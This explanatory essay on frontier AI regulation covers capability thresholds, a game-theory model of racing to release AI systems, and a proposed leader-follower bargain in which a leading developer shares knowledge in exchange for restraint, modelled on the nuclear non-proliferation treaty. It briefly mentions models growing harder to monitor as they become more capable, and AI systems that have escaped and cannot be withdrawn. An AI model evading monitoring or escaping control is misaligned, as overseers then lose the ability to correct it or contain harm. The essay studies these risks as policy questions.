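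Mowshowitz supports most of the proposal but doubts that companies would find it hard to satisfy. A company could write a risk report that met every formal requirement and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, that is separate from the scaling policy it actually uses. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. Amodei would let states go further than the federal law and keep companies liable for harm even if they complied, which would give them some reason to do more than the minimum.

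### Thresholds for every developer

Amodei and OpenAI both want capability thresholds that a developer may pass only with adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would set them and could block the training or deployment of a model whose safety had not kept up. According to Diario TI, he does not suggest specific values for the thresholds.

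In its statement of the same day, OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Below them, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability with perplexity and other tests. For the first threshold, it would look mainly at whether people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI gives no values either, and accepts that applying the standards would take judgement.

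A threshold gives the leader time for safety work without requiring anyone to measure the gap. Suppose the threshold is 175 on the capability scale, the leader is at 172 and the follower at 165, and both gain 1.25 points a month. The leader reaches the threshold in 2.4 months and the follower in 8, so the leader has 5.6 months to prove its safeguards are good enough before the follower arrives. Even then, the leader doesn't have to fear being overtaken, because the follower has to stop at the same point. Under a company policy like Anthropic's, the leader would have to stop while its rival was free to continue.

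The threshold also makes the two compete to satisfy the regulator, since once both have reached it, the first to do so moves ahead. This gives both a strong reason to do good safety research if the safeguards are hard to fake, but if a well-written report is enough, they can keep racing and just do more paperwork. A follower outside the law's reach would pass the leader, so a national threshold can hold the leader back for only about as long as its lead over foreign rivals.

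### What a model of release timing implies

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which gives it imperfect information about safety. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the later market.

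An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to a race to the bottom. There is an 80% chance that both firms' systems are safe and a 20% chance that neither is. A safe system earns its owner 10 in each period it is on the market, and an unsafe one costs its owner 50 in damages. Releasing now loses 2 on average in the first period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). A beta test would avoid that loss and still reveal whether the systems are safe. But if only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm earns 15 in the second period and the other earns 5.

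| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 8 | 4 |
| Firm releases now | 10 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each earns 6. If a regulator made both wait for the test, they would each earn 8, and nobody would suffer from an unsafe system. The firms should therefore support a rule that binds them both, even if they care only about profit.

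Choi and colleagues find that this outcome is more likely when the two technologies are more alike. A head start helps a firm only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise the firm has the market to itself anyway. If the two systems in the example were unrelated, both would be safe 64% of the time instead of 80%, and the head start would be worth 3.2 instead of 4. Developers that use similar methods, or train on each other's outputs, therefore have more reason to rush.

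In the same model, firms can also release early too rarely. When the technologies are similar and beta tests are poor, each firm would like the other to go first and discover the problems. Both may then wait, even though they would earn more in total by releasing. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from a race to the bottom, to releasing early too rarely, to not releasing early even if they cooperated. Firms may therefore rush most when the risk seems fairly low.

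Sometimes a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. This can happen when a firm learns more from the beta test than it could from watching its rival's release. Both firms waiting is then also an equilibrium, so a rule may only need to assure each firm that the other will wait.

Choi and colleagues first consider liability, which can make the firms' joint interests match society's. The share of the harm a firm should pay for is the share of the benefit it keeps. If a safe system earns its developer 10 and gives customers 30 of value beyond what they pay, the developer gets a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious, because it wouldn't count what its customers gain.

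Even with liability, each firm still wants to release before the other. Regulators would also have to reduce the advantage of going first or make the technologies less alike, and they have few ways to do either. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act. In their model, when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for both firms to wait.

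This supports mandatory tests before release, but a fixed waiting period helps only if the developer learns something during the wait. If only real use can reveal a problem, a delay postpones the discovery. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system prevents further harm. A company can't withdraw a system that has escaped or whose weights have been stolen, so the case for waiting is stronger than it is in the model.

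### Trading knowledge for restraint

No single government can impose a law on both an American leader and a Chinese follower, so they would need a bargain that both prefer to keep. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up a dangerous line of research. In the model, two states build up knowledge at an uncertain pace. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit but may also harm both states. Whoever first develops transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a dominant position, wins a large prize at the other's expense.

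The leader can't credibly promise to keep paying the follower to stay out of the race. Suppose the follower is 5 points behind and could still race effectively from up to 10 points behind. If it stops its research and the leader gains 1.25 points a month, the gap reaches 10 points after four months. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, so it stops. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. One large payment at the start fails too, because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

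Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again. If the leader shares enough to hold the gap at 5 points, the follower's threat to race is as credible after four years as after four months, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Sharing also saves the follower from repeating the leader's research and mistakes.

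The follower may refuse the bargain if the gap is too small, and the leader may not offer it if the gap is too large. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the follower would win a race with probability *p*. The follower's own research brings everyday benefits of 30 and costs 20, so racing is worth 10 + 100*p* to it. If the leader's discoveries are worth 30 to the follower, it accepts the bargain when *p* is below 20%. By sharing, the leader gives up 10 in commercial advantage but removes a *p* chance of losing the prize, so it offers the bargain only when *p* is above 10%.

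A follower close behind, with a 30% chance of winning, would rather race than bargain. A follower far behind, with a 5% chance, would accept a bargain, but the leader doesn't fear it enough to offer one. That follower races anyway, because the everyday benefits of its research cover the cost. If those benefits were only 5, racing would be worth 100*p* − 15, and a follower with a 5% chance would drop out without a bargain. These numbers are invented, but they match Stafford and Trager's result that a large gap can prevent a race when everyday benefits are small and can prevent a bargain when those benefits and the prize are large.

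In the model, neither side needs perfect monitoring, partly because a leader can usually hide a discovery only by giving up the profit from turning it into products. This is less true now that companies use unreleased AI models for their own work. The follower would probably want evaluators inside the leader's laboratories before it agreed to stop.

American companies would also have to block more distillation and other copying before they could offer Chinese developers the same knowledge in exchange for restraint, because those developers would have little reason to bargain for what they could copy.

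### The nuclear precedent

The bargain resembles the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to develop them, and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian programmes and helps countries run them more safely.

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers could rise greatly within a decade. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They think civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt not to develop nuclear weapons and Ukraine not to keep those on its territory. They also credit other causes, including the protection many countries get from a nuclear-armed ally. Nobody knows how many of the remaining countries would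 have built a bomb without the treaty, so the count alone can't show how much the assistance achieved.

Ukraine's case also shows the danger of giving up a threat. It surrendered its Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s partly in return for security assurances, including from Russia, which invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A follower in AI that lost the ability to resume its research would likewise depend on the leader's goodwill.

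Critics of the treaty worry that civilian assistance has spread the technology needed for weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, tested its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The objection is hard to answer because the bargain depends on what the critics fear, which is that the follower could race again. The leader keeps its word only if the follower has that ability, and every discovery the leader shares helps preserve it. Stafford and Trager accept this risk in return for fewer dangerous deployments while the bargain lasts.

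The risk may be larger in AI, because safe technology is harder to separate from dangerous technology. A power station needs uranium enriched to only a few per cent, and inspectors can check whether a country is enriching it further. But a better training method improves both medical models and cyberweapons. The leader could share finished products, such as access to a model for drug research, and keep its training methods secret. However, those products would do less to keep the follower close behind, so the leader would be under less pressure to keep its promise.
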